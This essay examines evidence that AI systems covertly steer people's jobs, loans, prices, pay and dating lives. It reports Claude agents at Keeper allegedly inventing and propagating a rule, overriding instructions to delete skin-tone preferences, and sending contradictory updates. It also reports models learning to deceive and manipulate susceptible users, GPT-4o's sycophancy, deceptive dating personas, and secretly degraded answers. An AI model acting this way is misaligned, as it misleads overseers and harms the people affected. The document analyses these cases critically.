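"Self-preference" may not be the right name, because GPT-4o preferred summaries by another model, DeepSeek-V3, to its own. Part of the effect could be a general preference for machine-written prose, though this makes no practical difference to someone who didn't use a machine. The models also saw only the two summaries, with no work history or job description, so the effect in real screening is probably smaller. Telling LLaMA 3.3 to ignore who had written the text cut its self-preference from 79% to 30%, but the same instruction only cut GPT-4o's from 82% to 61%. Xu and colleagues also had each of three models take a majority vote with two small models, which brought self-preference down to 30% or less in all three cases. An employer that knows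 about the problem can fix much of it with simple measures like these.

### The cut-off

A score affects an applicant only once the employer decides how many people to consider. Suppose 250 people applied for the accounting job and the firm considers the top 25. Scores tend to bunch together, so there might be ten applicants within each point around the cut-off. Taking two points off the applicant's score would then move her from about 15th place to about 35th, and the firm would no longer consider her. Losing two points would not change whether the firm considered the person in first place or in 200th. Someone who wanted to exclude her could therefore do it with a small adjustment that would hardly change the average score of the 250.

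The firm can also move the cut-off after the scores are in. If it shortens the list from 25 to 20, the rule still looks neutral, but the firm could already know which five people it is removing.

Employers may also ask a language model which hiring criteria to use. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that models lean consistently to one side on questions such as employment gaps or remote work, often by rejecting one position more strongly than they endorse the other. A recruiter who takes such an answer as neutral could build that lean into the criteria, affecting every applicant who, for example, took two years off to look after a parent. The models also uniformly favoured using AI in hiring, which makes them a poor source of advice on whether to buy it.

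All the applicant sees of this is a standard rejection email, if one comes.

### What the recruiter sees

Many employers say that a person makes the final decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a 2024 survey by Resume Builder, a CV-writing website, in which 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) quotes Wilson as saying that 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools don't reject anyone without human review. The two figures may describe the same survey answers, although as worded the first is a share of all companies and the second a share of those that use the tools. Two years on, both are probably out of date. Karvonen and Marks note that LinkedIn and Indeed have deployed language-model systems and process hundreds of millions of candidate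 profiles.

Human review protects the applicant only if reviewers depart from the ranking when it is wrong. Wilson and colleagues tested this with 528 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant read a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. The first round involved no AI. In the other three, participants saw recommendations the researchers wrote to be neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers took the moderate level from real models' behaviour, and also reversed it to see whether people would follow a bias in the other direction.

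| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI favoured white candidates | High-status jobs: people chose mostly white candidates | Low-status jobs: AI favoured white candidates | Low-status jobs: people chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
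| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

At the moderate level, people's choices matched the AI's almost exactly. They resisted a little when the bias was total.

The 90% doesn't mean that 90% of the other group missed out. Participants picked three of the four qualified candidates, so they always took two from one group and one from the other. Without bias, each candidate had about a 75% chance of an interview. In the severe condition for high-status jobs, a man in the favoured group had about a 95% chance and a man in the other group about 55%. With moderate bias, the chances were about 88% and 63%, still a large gap for candidates with equally good CVs.

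Most participants were not professional recruiters, and their choices had no consequences. They picked the unqualified candidate in 345 of 2,300 rounds, which suggests that some were barely reading. However, Wilson and colleagues set the time limit to match the minute or so that a real screener spends on a CV, and participants with hiring experience did not behave differently from the rest. A more important limitation is that the qualified candidates were equally good, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse candidate, and they had little else to go on. They might well have overruled it if one candidate had been clearly better.

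People who thought poorly of the AI were only partly protected from its influence. When the AI was severely biased towards non-white candidates for high-status jobs, the choices of people who called its recommendations poor still shifted by about 45 points from those they made without AI. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made participants about 13 points more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype of the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

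In *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) treat this as a threat to the reviewer's autonomy. The AI's advice does influence the reviewer, much like the analysts and physicians in the experiments on AI advisers. But the applicant loses the interview, and she never saw the advice. If she asked why, the reviewer might answer sincerely, believing the judgement was his own.

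### Loans

A lender's model usually estimates the chance that a borrower will fall behind on payments. The lender uses one threshold to decide whether she gets the loan, and others to set her limit and interest rate. If the lender refuses anyone above 8%, she would be approved at an estimate of 7.8% and refused at 8.2%. In the United States the lender would then have to give her its main reasons for refusing, but a reason such as "insufficient income" wouldn't show how close she was to approval.

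A worse interest rate is harder to notice than a refusal. On a £10,000 loan over five years, paying 9% instead of 7% costs about £10 more a month, or £570 in total. The borrower sees only one offer and can't tell that the same lender would have given her a better one if its model had scored her slightly differently. A lower credit limit could also count against her the next time she applies for a loan, even if it appears to cost her nothing now. If she owes £900 on a card, she is using 30% of a £3,000 limit but 60% of a £1,500 one, and many credit scores treat heavy use as a sign of risk.

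There is much less evidence that language models shift lending decisions than that they shift hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks used an existing set of short test scenarios, some of them about credit, and found that warnings against discrimination largely removed the bias in those scenarios. Their more realistic prompts, which included company details, were all about hiring, so it is unknown whether such details would bring the bias back for loans.

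It is hard to measure how many lenders use AI, partly because lenders were scoring borrowers by formula decades before language models and people disagree about which formulas count as AI. An opinion article in Common Dreams cites an estimate by TechTonic Justice, the author's campaigning organisation, that AI decides some key aspect of life for 92 million low-income Americans. That total combines credit with jobs, housing and public benefits, so it doesn't show how many loans are affected.

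### Prices

Online shops can show each customer a different price, and customers rarely compare screens. In September 2025, researchers had 437 volunteers fill baskets on Instacart, an American grocery delivery platform, to compare the prices they were shown (Groundwork Collaborative with Consumer Reports, *Same Cart Different Price*, 2025). In each of five tests, everyone added the same 18 to 20 items from the same shop at the same time and sent in screenshots. Screenshots from 193 people were complete enough to use.

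About 74% of the items had more than one price. The highest price for those items was on average 13% above the lowest, and up to 23% above it. Whole baskets varied by about 7%. At one Safeway in Seattle, the same groceries cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, and only 8% of shoppers saw the lowest total. Groundwork Collaborative calculates that this could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. But the 7% is the gap between the cheapest and most expensive baskets, so a family would pay that much extra only if it were in the most expensive group every time. If shoppers were randomly reassigned to a price group on each trip, much of the difference would even out.

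Instacart replied that it assigned customers to price groups at random and used no personal or demographic data. It also said that retailers set their own prices and that only ten retail partners took part. The test results fit the claim of random assignment, since age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart did not explain the price differences. But with only 193 people, the researchers could easily have missed a small effect. Target denied any business relationship with Instacart, which then acknowledged that it had been adding its own charge to Target's prices and testing how large to make it.

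Instacart ended its price-testing programme in December 2025. According to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025), the programme was meant to help retailers learn what customers would pay. In its announcement, Instacart admitted that the tests had fallen short of customers' expectations but denied that they were dynamic or surveillance pricing.

Instacart did not disclose the price test to shoppers. In its marketing for the pricing software, it told retailers that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment" and called the price changes negligible. If shoppers were assigned prices at random, the test was not covert steering, because it pushed no particular shopper in a particular direction. But Groundwork Collaborative also found that the company could use age, household income and purchase history as factors in its experiments. If prices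 had instead been based on an estimate of how much each shopper would put up with, the test would have been steering, and the shopper's screen would have looked the same.

One finding was that shoppers at a Washington Safeway all saw ketchup at $4.99 but were shown different crossed-out "original" prices, ranging from $5.29 to $5.59. A higher original price did not change what shoppers paid, but it may have made them more willing to buy.

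### Pay

Work platforms can vary pay in the same way. Uber used to take a fixed 25% of each fare in Britain. It introduced dynamic pricing there in 2023, according to the TUC, Britain's trade union federation. Its share now varies from trip to trip. Drivers see what a trip will pay and can turn it down. Since December 2024 they have also seen Uber's average share for the week, but not its share of each fare.

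Researchers at the University of Oxford worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps drivers use data protection law to obtain their records from Uber. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) covers 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024. Morning Star's *Uber's dynamic pricing slashes driver wages, study finds* reports that average hourly pay, after inflation but before fuel, insurance and other costs, fell 14%, from £22.20 to £19.06. Passengers paid more, and Uber's median share of the fare rose in the year after it introduced dynamic pricing, reaching 50% or more on some trips. Reuben Binns, the lead author, told the University of Oxford that the company takes a larger cut of more expensive trips.

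An Uber spokesman responded that such shares were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that the company's share had been stable for many years. Uber could take 50% of some fares and still average less over a week, but a stable share is harder to reconcile with the rise in the median, unless the drivers in the study were unusual. They may have been, since they requested their data through an organisation that supports workers, and drivers with a grievance are more likely to do that. Hourly pay can also fall because more drivers are competing for the same passengers. American data suggest that a share above 25% isn't peculiar to this group. *FairFare* (2025), which drew on 76,625 rides by 45 drivers, puts the overall share at 30% of an average charge of $24.71, though those drivers may also be unusual because labour organisers recruited them.

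A driver would find a small cut very hard to notice, because fares already vary with time, distance and demand. If the software offered him 50p less per trip than other drivers, and he did sixty trips a week, he would lose about £1,500 in a fifty-week year. The Oxford study found a general fall in pay, but it did not show that Uber singled out individual drivers for lower offers.

### From groups to one person

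Most of this evidence shows either unintended bias or companies trying to increase revenue. It establishes that AI systems can change people's circumstances, but not that anyone uses them to shape a specific person's future.

To covertly steer a particular person, these systems would have to do a little more than they already do. The software would have to identify her, which is easy when her name is on the application or she has an account. It would also need something to make it treat her differently, and an operator could add a line to a prompt or a mark to her record. Keeping up the pressure would be harder. If she applied to thirty employers that used unrelated products, a low score at one would not affect the others, but a supplier that served all thirty could mark her down at every one.

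Outsiders cannot easily check whether this happens. Aylin Caliskan, the Washington experiment's senior author, told the university that getting real hiring data is "almost impossible" because they are sensitive and private. The commercial motive is also weaker than for general price rises. A lender can make money by charging thousands of borrowers slightly more, but it gains almost nothing by holding one of them back. Such treatment is more likely when somebody already has a reason to care about a particular person, for example when an employer wants to keep out a known union organiser.

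## Where the direction comes from

An employer who uses ranking software to keep out a union organiser has chosen the direction. The direction may also come from the company that built the model or from the model's training, without anyone at the deployer asking for it. By the end of November 2026 there were reported cases of each, though some are much easier to check than others.

### Orders from a deployer

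A deployer can make a language model steer people just by writing the aim into the system prompt, which takes little technical skill. Researchers did this with the chatbots that recommended sponsored books, and a company in China seems to have done it to thousands of people looking for a partner.

Gulf News' *Anthropic says users couldn't tell AI personas from humans* describes the operation, which Anthropic found among the customers of its language model, Claude. An app studio used Claude to help build more than 20 dating apps, and then to play many of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these invented personas talked with at least 25,000 users. The studio advertised the apps as a place to meet real people.

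The personas had instructions not to reveal that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through set stages. Sending messages used up a quota, which users could refill by buying coins in the app. The studio therefore earned more when a conversation continued than when it led to a date. The personas wrote about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, an average of up to 94 per user, or nearly seven a day.

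A user in the United States saw about one real person on the apps for every three personas. The real people were gig workers who could earn money from messages, video calls and social media follows. They could do things a persona could not do convincingly, such as appear live on video, while another AI model suggested replies for them to send. A live call from one of them might well have reassured a suspicious user about the others. The studio's software also recorded which users were starting to doubt that their matches were human.

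The studio steered people by both routes. The conversations influenced users' choice to keep writing and paying. The apps also changed what users saw, by inventing likes and profile visits and filling most of the feed with people who did not exist. Someone who wanted a partner could spend weeks on the apps with little chance of meeting one. This may have been the most serious harm, but counts of users and messages don't show how long people stayed, how much they spent or whether they would have met someone elsewhere.

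Anthropic is the source for all of this. It could see the instructions and messages that passed through Claude, so it was well placed to describe them, but it has an interest in showing that it catches misuse. It banned the accounts and passed its findings to Apple, Google and the other AI companies whose models the studio had used. The studio had written its direction down, so there is little doubt about where it came from. Claude did not need any aim of its own, and another model would probably have worked just as well for the studio.

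### A developer's hidden limits

A developer can build a direction into the model itself without even the deployer knowing. The best-documented example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 with a system card, a document describing the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Pearl (2026) quotes a passage about people who use the model to develop advanced AI in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards for this use would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively.

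Anthropic listed three methods. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, for example by adding an instruction that the user never sees. A steering vector changes the model's internal calculations. The company replaces the model's internal vector v with v + αs, where s is a direction linked to a certain behaviour and α sets the strength of the change. Karvonen and Marks used a similar method to remove bias from hiring decisions. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains a small part of the model, or a small addition to it, which the company can switch on for only some requests.

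With any of these methods, the answer can look like the model's best work. A researcher who asked for faster training code might get code that ran correctly but slowly, and assume it was slow because the problem was hard.

According to Freedom Bunker, which reposted a ZeroHedge article on the affair, the safeguards covered software for the main stage of a model's training, systems that spread training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. But a team that trains large models sends many such requests, so it could have triggered the safeguards repeatedly.

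WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* reports that Anthropic said it had introduced the safeguards because Claude was becoming increasingly effective at accelerating AI research. Infobae describes the purpose as stopping competitors from using Fable 5 to develop rival systems, which Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited. Either motive might have led to the same safeguards, so the choice doesn't reveal which mattered more. Neither motive explains the secrecy, but an open refusal would presumably have prompted people to rephrase their requests until one got through.

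AI researchers objected at once. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote that the policy painted Anthropic as "anti-science" (Fortune, 2026). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies have exaggerated safety risks to justify monopolistic behaviour. Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect told WIRED that developers would not have known whether they were breaking Anthropic's rules, and that the policy could have hindered outside firms that test models for safety and reliability. Brown's objection holds whatever Anthropic's motives were, because a firm that unknowingly tested a weakened model would publish misleading results.

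Anthropic withdrew the hidden safeguards on 10 June and apologised, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restrictions but made them visible, according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. A user who triggers one now learns that the model has refused the request or passed it to a weaker model.

It is debatable whether the original policy was covert steering. Engadget reports that the model's documentation did not mention the restriction, but Anthropic plainly described it in the system card. Anyone who had read the card would have known that the limits existed and in which direction they pushed. But Anthropic hid each use of the policy, so even those readers could not have known whether it had affected a particular answer, and people who used products built on Fable 5 had little reason to read the card at all.

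The safeguards also affected people's work on AI rather than their wider lives. Poor answers can delay a project, but two days of them are unlikely to have changed anyone's career. The episode is more useful as evidence that a developer can weaken a model's answers for a chosen group of users without those users being able to tell, and that a leading developer was willing to do so.

In November 2026, users accused Anthropic of still degrading Claude's answers about AI research. Pietro Schirano, a software entrepreneur, claimed that Claude models tried to sabotage machine-learning research at every stage. Anthropic's spokesman Edwin Arbus replied that the company did not degrade such answers while serving the model, Pearl reports. It had limited some research skills of a newer model, Fable 5.2, during training and announced this at launch. Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*,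 notes that Fable 5.2 does worse than the rival model GLM-5.3 on benchmarks of AI development. That is roughly what one would expect from the announced limits.

The evidence for anything more is thin. A developer who posts as Astropulse published images from two models he had trained to draw pixel art. The one Claude had helped to build still produced broken pictures after 24,000 training steps, while the one built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced clean ones after 4,000. According to Freedom Bunker, Arbus objected that the work with Neon had started from what Claude had already done. Breunig had seen screenshots and hearsay, but no complete records or experiments that others could repeat.

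*Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026) reports a small experiment that came closer to a proper test. Researchers gave Anthropic's programming agent the same tasks with three different descriptions. One contained only the task, another added that the code would become training data for a new model, and a third added that no human would review it. When the task was to speed up code for graphics chips, the added descriptions raised the cost of a session by 42% to 62%, and the code was up to 25% worse. But in a larger rerun, the gap in quality shrank and was no longer statistically conclusive. On a simpler task, repairing a bug in training code, the agent took more steps but found the same fix every time. The agent may just have been checking its work more carefully.

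### Training that rewards changing people

A system can acquire a direction without anyone choosing it. This can happen when its reward in training depends on how people respond, because it may earn more reward by changing people than by serving them.

A recommender trained on total clicks over time, for instance, has an incentive to change its users' tastes. Suppose a reader clicks on 8% of ordinary headlines and 6% of angry ones, but the rate for angry ones rises to 12% after he has seen a hundred of them. The first hundred angry headlines bring in two fewer clicks than ordinary ones would have, but every hundred after that bring in four more.

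Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that rewarding a system only for the immediate click can fail to prevent steering. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system changes the mix of inputs it later receives, for example by changing its users' tastes or driving some of them away. In the paper's simplest test, a learner could take a larger reward now or accept a smaller one and be better off at the next step. A learner trained only on immediate reward should always take the larger one. But when the researchers added an outer layer of training that periodically copied the most successful learners and discarded the least successful, some learners began to give up immediate reward for a better next step.

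The outer layer compared results over a longer period, which brought back the incentive that the inner layer left out. A company might do the same by accident if it rewarded each version of a recommender for the next click but kept whichever version had the best monthly figures. Krueger and colleagues also remedied this in their tests by moving learners between environments, so that no learner benefited from the changes it had caused. These were toy simulations, so they show how the incentive can arise, but not that any real recommender has acted on it.

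Language models make the problem more personal because they can infer a lot about someone from what she writes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model on ratings from simulated users. As a booking assistant, it learned to claim that bookings had gone through when they had failed. As a therapist, it learned to encourage harmful habits in the users who rated it more highly for doing so.

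Williams and colleagues then trained a model with users of whom only 2% rewarded manipulation. The model learned to recognise these users and manipulate them, while still behaving well with nearly everyone else. Suppose manipulation raises approval among the susceptible 2% from 50% to 90%. Average approval rises by only 0.8 percentage points, but the model loses no approval elsewhere, since it can treat the other 98% as before. Someone testing the model as a typical user would see nothing wrong.

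They also tried to prevent this by mixing in ordinary safety training or having another language model filter the training conversations. Both methods helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation. The experiment's main weakness is that language models played the users, and the researchers had designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. It may be harder to tell which real people are susceptible.

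Later research suggests the problem extends beyond this one design. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social-media users. In the sales task, sales rose 6.3% and deceptive marketing rose 14%. Such behaviour appeared even when the models were instructed to be truthful.

Something similar happened outside the laboratory in April 2025, when OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The company had made several changes to the training, including rewarding the model for thumbs-up ratings from users. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update after three days. It believed that the changes together had weakened the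 main reward signal, which had limited such behaviour.

Nobody had instructed the model to flatter users, so the episode is good evidence that a deployed model can learn to influence people in ways its developer did not want. It is weaker evidence of steering, because a model that agrees with everyone pushes each person further the way they already lean instead of toward a particular outcome. OpenAI did not report that the model had singled out susceptible users, and three days is too short to show how anyone's life would have changed.

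### The Keeper case

AI agents may also adopt a direction after training, while they are working. Jake Kozloski, chief executive of the matchmaking company Keeper, claims that this happened to his product. Keeper's engineers use Claude to write code, and in late November 2026 Kozloski alleged that Claude agents had gone against their instructions and removed members' skin-tone preferences from the software that predicts whom a member will find attractive. If he is right, the agents affected people who had not used Claude themselves, by changing whom the app would suggest to them.

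Kozloski published a timeline drawn from Claude's logs, Slack messages, and the history of the code. The table follows Faisal's (2026) account in *Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences*. A sub-agent is an agent that does part of a task for another agent.

| Date in 2026 | What happened, according to Keeper |
|---|---|
| 15 October | An engineer tells Claude to test every preference about looks that members have stated, including hair colour, eye colour and skin tone. |
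| 20 October | The head of machine learning asks for members' ethnicity to go into the model, and for each feature to stay unless it makes the model less accurate. Claude agrees. |
| 20 October, an hour later | A sub-agent that plans the work labels ethnicity a protected trait and blocks it unless the leadership approves. |
| 20 October, half an hour after that | A sub-agent that criticises the work extends the block to skin tone. |
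| 22 October | Claude shortens an update for the leadership and leaves out skin tone. It tells an engineer that members' preferences about skin tone should stay, but another sub-agent removes them and presents this as a correction. |
| 19 November | Claude drafts an update confirming that all stated preferences are working. |

Keeper calculated that about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences. The code dropped a whole entry if any part of it concerned skin tone. In one of the tests Kozloski published, a member had marked light skin and blue eyes as very important, and the software discarded both. Freedom Bunker reports that nearly a quarter of the losses included traits unrelated to skin tone.

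The 6.5% is the share of members whose preferences disappeared. It doesn't measure how different their matches were, which would depend on how much weight the software gave to looks and how many suitable people Keeper had to suggest. Some members may have seen much the same people as before.

If the timeline is accurate, no single agent decided to discard the preferences. One agent wrote a rule that required approval for ethnicity, a second extended it to skin tone, and a third applied it by deleting what members had written. Each seems to have treated text from an earlier agent as part of its instructions. A rule can persist this way after the reason for it is lost, and can become stricter each time another agent applies it.

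Anthropic's explanation is similar. Arbus denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work, and wrote that some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it has made for itself during a long task. Infobae reports that Anthropic had seen the same problem in Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and its own internal work. Mint reports that the change to Keeper's code listed Opus 5.5 as a co-author. Arbus advised users to ask Claude to review its rules and remove those it had made up.

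Overcaution explains why a rule would persist, but not why Claude made this one. Breunig suggests that in matters such as privacy, copyright and regulation, Claude falls back on its training wherever the user has not specified what to do. Anti-discrimination rules often treat ethnicity as a protected trait, and a model that has learned this may apply it to a dating app, where members are choosing for themselves. But by Kozloski's account, Keeper had specified what to do. Overcaution also doesn't explain why Claude left skin tone out of the update for the leadership. Claude may have omitted it simply to shorten the text, though Kozloski takes the omission as part of a cover-up.

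Freedom Bunker gives another example of apparent overcaution. Youssof Al Toukhi, a mobile game developer, said that Claude had treated a four-day-old draft consultation paper as law, and that this broke advertisement tracking for 60% of his test players. He counted 58 such policies in his game and attributed about 40 to AI agents and the rest to colleagues or unfinished settings. It is hard to see what Anthropic would gain from this, so the example fits misplaced caution better than a hidden commercial aim.

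The evidence for Kozloski's account is mixed. He published the code change and a test showing its effect, which are fairly strong evidence of what the software did. The case that Claude acted deliberately rests on redacted excerpts that his own company selected and on an audit by Gemini 4 Neon. He had asked Neon to look for "subtle sabotage by Anthropic models", as he wrote in a post quoted in La Nación's *Programadores acusan a la IA Claude de "sabotear" su trabajo*. A model given that request is likely to describe an ordinary mistake as sabotage. Claude's own admissions would not help much either, because models tend to apologise to an angry user even when they have made a good choice, as Breunig observes.

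Kozloski also accused Claude of deliberately spoiling software that estimates members' IQ, but he had not released the logs for that claim when Mint reported it. He has offered to go through the material with independent researchers over a live screen-share. They could check whether the excerpts are genuine and what came before and after them, though they might still disagree about why the agents acted as they did.

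A writer known as Crémieux, one of the two people Kozloski invited to check the logs, disputed that the change had been silent. Freedom Bunker reports that on 22 October Claude had told an engineer that "the fix drops those preferences", and that one line in the summary submitted with the code for review also mentioned it. Nobody at Keeper noticed. Kozloski answered that the company produces about a million lines of code a week, that only an automated program had read every line, and that nobody had asked for the rule.

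Crémieux's objection seems right about Keeper, which had the information. But Claude also told an engineer on the same day that the preferences would stay, so the company received contradictory accounts. Blame depends a good deal on whether it should have noticed the contradiction. The members had no access to the review summary, and as far as they knew, the app was still using what they had written. If the preferences did disappear, the change was covert for them even if Claude was entirely open with Keeper.

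Pearl reports that some people found the product itself objectionable, and they may be glad that it gave less weight to skin tone. But the agents would have pushed members' matches in the same direction whether or not the change was an improvement.

Anthropic observed similar behaviour in simulated deployments, where agents altered records or hid a change to code. The researchers sought out situations in which a failure could do harm, so the results show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is. The findings make Kozloski's account more plausible but don't confirm it.

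### What has happened in real use

A deployer's orders are the best-documented source of covert steering in real use. The dating apps had written instructions, a way to profit from them and thousands of users. The Fable 5 safeguards are a real example of a developer's hidden design, but they lasted two days, concerned technical work and were partly disclosed.

Evidence of learned steering comes mostly from experiments. GPT-4o's flattery reached the public, but models have learned to pick out and manipulate susceptible people only in simulations. If independent researchers confirm Keeper's account, it would be a case of AI agents adopting a direction of their own and changing the circumstances of people who had never used them.

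There is still no publicly documented case of an AI system forming a long-range plan to shape a particular person's life and acting on it. The known cases have simpler explanations. The app studio wanted to sell coins, and Anthropic wanted to limit help with AI research. The agents at Keeper may only have been applying a rule that other agents had written two days earlier. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because a plan of small interventions over many months would be much harder to notice than thousands of invented people on a dating app.

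## How much a small intervention can change a life

A plan to shape one person's life would be hard to notice but also hard to carry out. Changing the average outcome of a large group is much easier than steering one chosen person to a chosen outcome, and most of the evidence that small interventions matter is about groups.

A small bias can reliably change the total over many cases, but not the outcome of a particular one. On a European roulette wheel, a bet on red wins slightly less than half the time because one of the 37 pockets is green. Over a million spins, that makes the casino almost certain to profit, but it doesn't ensure that a particular customer loses tonight. Similarly, a firm that wants to hire fewer older people can mark them all down a little if it doesn't care which ones miss out. A similarly small intervention wouldn't reliably keep one particular woman from ever becoming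 an accountant.

### How small disadvantages add up

Suppose a job seeker sends 50 applications a year, each with a 2% chance of an offer. If the results are independent, her chance of at least one offer is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If all 50 employers use software that marks her down, lowering each chance to 1.6%, her chance of at least one offer falls to 1 − 0.984^50, or about 55%.

On a single application, her chance of an offer falls by 0.4 percentage points, too little for her or the employer to notice. Over the year, her chance of getting at least one offer falls by about eight percentage points. She would need an average of 62.5 applications instead of 50 to get an offer, so at the same pace her expected wait grows from a year to fifteen months.

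The effect depends heavily on how many of the employers use the software.

| Employers, out of 50, that mark her down | Chance of at least one offer in a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 63.6% |
| 1 | 63.4% |
| 10 | 62.1% |
| 25 | 59.7% |
| 50 | 55.4% |

These figures are close to the worst case. Over 50 applications, cutting someone's chance at each one by a fifth reduces their overall chance of an offer most when each application starts with about a 2% chance. Someone with a 10% chance each time would still be almost certain of an offer after the same cut (98.5% instead of 99.5%), though it might come later or be for a worse job. Real applications also aren't independent, since employers all see the same CV. Some people will fail everywhere and others will succeed several times, whatever the software does, so the average loss is probably smaller than eight points.

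The same arithmetic shows why groups are easier to steer than individuals. Among 10,000 people like the job seeker, about 6,360 would get an offer in a normal year and about 5,540 if the software marked them all down. Luck would rarely move either total by more than 100, so whoever ran the software could count on a drop of roughly 800. The effect on any one person is far less certain. About 55% would get an offer despite the software, about 36% would not get one even without it, and the software would change the outcome for only the remaining 8%, or one person in twelve.

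If the number of vacancies is fixed, somebody else gets the jobs that these people lose. The average for all applicants then stays the same, and a count of people in work would show no change. Those who get the jobs have no reason to complain and probably don't know that they have gained.

### LinkedIn's contact suggestions

The best evidence from real use comes from LinkedIn. Between 2015 and 2019, the company experimented on about 20 million members by altering "People You May Know", the feature that suggests new contacts. UPI (2022) reports that LinkedIn did not notify them. A team led by LinkedIn's Karthik Rajkumar and Guillaume Saint-Jacques, with researchers from MIT, Harvard and Stanford, later used the results to test an old sociological theory that people find jobs through acquaintances more often than through close friends.

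Some versions of the algorithm led members to add more "strong ties", people with whom they already shared many contacts, while others led them to add more "weak ties", with whom they shared few. The researchers counted a job as coming through a contact if, when the member joined the company, the contact had worked there for at least a year and the two had been connected for at least a year.

Random assignment was essential because people looking for work also tend to add contacts, which makes it hard to tell which causes which. The team therefore used only the differences in new contacts that the experiments had produced. In the experiments, moderately weak ties were the most useful for finding a job, although strong ties had looked more useful in the ordinary data.

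A New York Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted in 2022 overstates how much the experiments changed each member's job prospects. It reports that the useful contacts shared about ten connections with a member, while the less useful ones shared more than twenty, and that members who received more suggestions of the first kind were twice as likely to get jobs at those contacts' companies. The clear differences were in the effect of each added contact. When the team compared totals for each member, the differences between types of contact were too uncertain to confirm. The chance that any one new contact led to a job was also well under 1%, so doubling it still leaves it small.

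A small effect on each member can still matter a great deal across a large platform. The different versions of LinkedIn's algorithm changed the average number of new weak ties by only a fraction of one contact per member. Suppose a version adds 0.2 useful contacts per member, and each contact raises the chance of a job by 0.2 percentage points. The average member's chance rises by 0.04 points, too little for anyone to notice. Among 16 million members, roughly the number in the 2019 experiments, that would amount to 6,400 jobs. LinkedIn could be fairly confident of the total without being able to identify anyone who got a job because of the change.

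A job at a contact's company is not necessarily an extra job, because the member might otherwise have found work elsewhere or, as in the example with fixed vacancies, another member might have got the job. The researchers did not measure whether the new jobs paid better or lasted. The 2019 experiments were too recent for them to follow job changes, so for those they looked at job applications over three months.

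Rajkumar told the newspaper that "No one was put at a disadvantage to find a job". This is hard to reconcile with his own result, unless he meant that nobody did worse than under the usual algorithm. Michael Zimmer, who directs a centre for data ethics at Marquette University, thought the findings suggested that some users had better access to jobs than others. LinkedIn replied that it had followed its user agreement and privacy policy, but it had not explicitly stated in its privacy policy or its policy for outside researchers that it might run tests on its members.

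LinkedIn assigned members at random, so its experiments, like Instacart's price test, were not covert steering. But it could have used the same software to give less useful suggestions to members it chose.

### What one loan decision does

LinkedIn's experiments applied a small change to millions of people. A small change to one person's credit score can also matter a lot if it moves her across a lender's cut-off. *Credit, Income, and Income Inequality* (Delis, Fringuellotti and Ongena, 2020) measured how much the lender's decision in such cases changes a person's income years later.

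One study used records from a large bank in northern Europe covering 61,863 loan applications that 15,628 owners of small firms made between 2002 and 2016. The bank gave each applicant a score, which the applicant could not see, and approved the loan if the score was above a cut-off. Owners just above and just below the cut-off were nearly alike in income and other respects, so if their incomes later diverged, the loan decision was the likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, and it comes close to a random experiment for people near the cut-off.

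*Credit and entrepreneurs' income* (Delis, Fringuellotti and colleagues, 2025) reports that business owners who got a bank loan had incomes 11% higher after five years, adjusted for inflation, than applicants the bank turned down. For someone who would otherwise earn €40,000, that is €4,400 a year. The owners mostly gained by investing the money in their firms. The effect was larger for poorer owners, women and people with young firms, so covertly turning an approval into a refusal would do the most harm to people who already find it hard to borrow.

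As with a hiring cut-off, a single point could decide whether an owner near the threshold got the loan, though the loan itself was not a small intervention.

The 11% may not apply to most borrowers. To follow people's incomes, Delis and colleagues kept only owners who applied more than once and had no lending relationship with another bank. An owner who can easily borrow elsewhere would presumably lose less from a refusal. But the data may also miss some of the worst results, because an owner who closed her firm after a refusal might never apply again.

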